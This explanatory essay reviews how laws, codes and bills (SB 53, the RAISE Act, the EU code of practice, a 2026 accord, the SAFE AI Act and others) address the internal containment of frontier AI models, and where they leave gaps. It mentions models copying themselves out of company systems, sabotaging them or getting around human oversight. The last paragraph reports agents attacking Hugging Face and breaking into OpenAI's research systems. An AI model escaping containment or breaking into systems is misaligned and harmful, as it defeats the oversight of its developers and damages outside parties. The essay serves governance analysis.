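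SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to follow its own framework. A company could therefore be fined for failing to test its models in a sealed environment if its framework promised such tests, but not if the framework left them out. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

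The RAISE Act similarly requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fast reports may help other companies fix the same weakness, but they come after containment has failed at one company.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Its chapter on safety and security treats a model that might copy itself out of a company's systems, or sabotage them, as a kind of insider threat. It lists sandboxes, such as virtual machines, among the protections companies should use. However, signing the code is voluntary, and signatories can use other protections that achieve the same goal. The EU law behind the code mainly concerns models that companies put on the European market, so it may not apply to a model used only for internal research.

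In the US, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies should make sure their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team, an outside auditor and a committee of the board are supposed to check that the controls work. The accord describes what a box should achieve but leaves each company to decide how. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

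The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The government could also limit how quickly capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The rival MONITOR Act requires approval before a company releases a model, so a company might avoid needing approval by keeping the model internal. A third bill, the FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

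Even the SAFE AI Act leaves a gap. A model has to run during training and early testing before it is ready for a government test, and Hashim and colleagues describe no rule for how the developer should contain it during that time. The government's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which would give them a stronger reason to use a box, although a company still can't pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns.

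California's suit against OpenAI could lead to a duty of this kind without a new law. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a court agrees, other companies will have good reason to strengthen their test environments, even if the judgment doesn't define an adequate box. But the case depends on harm to people outside the company. When agents broke into OpenAI's own research systems later that month, there was no outside victim to complain, and a company that kept such an incident to itself might never be sued over it.
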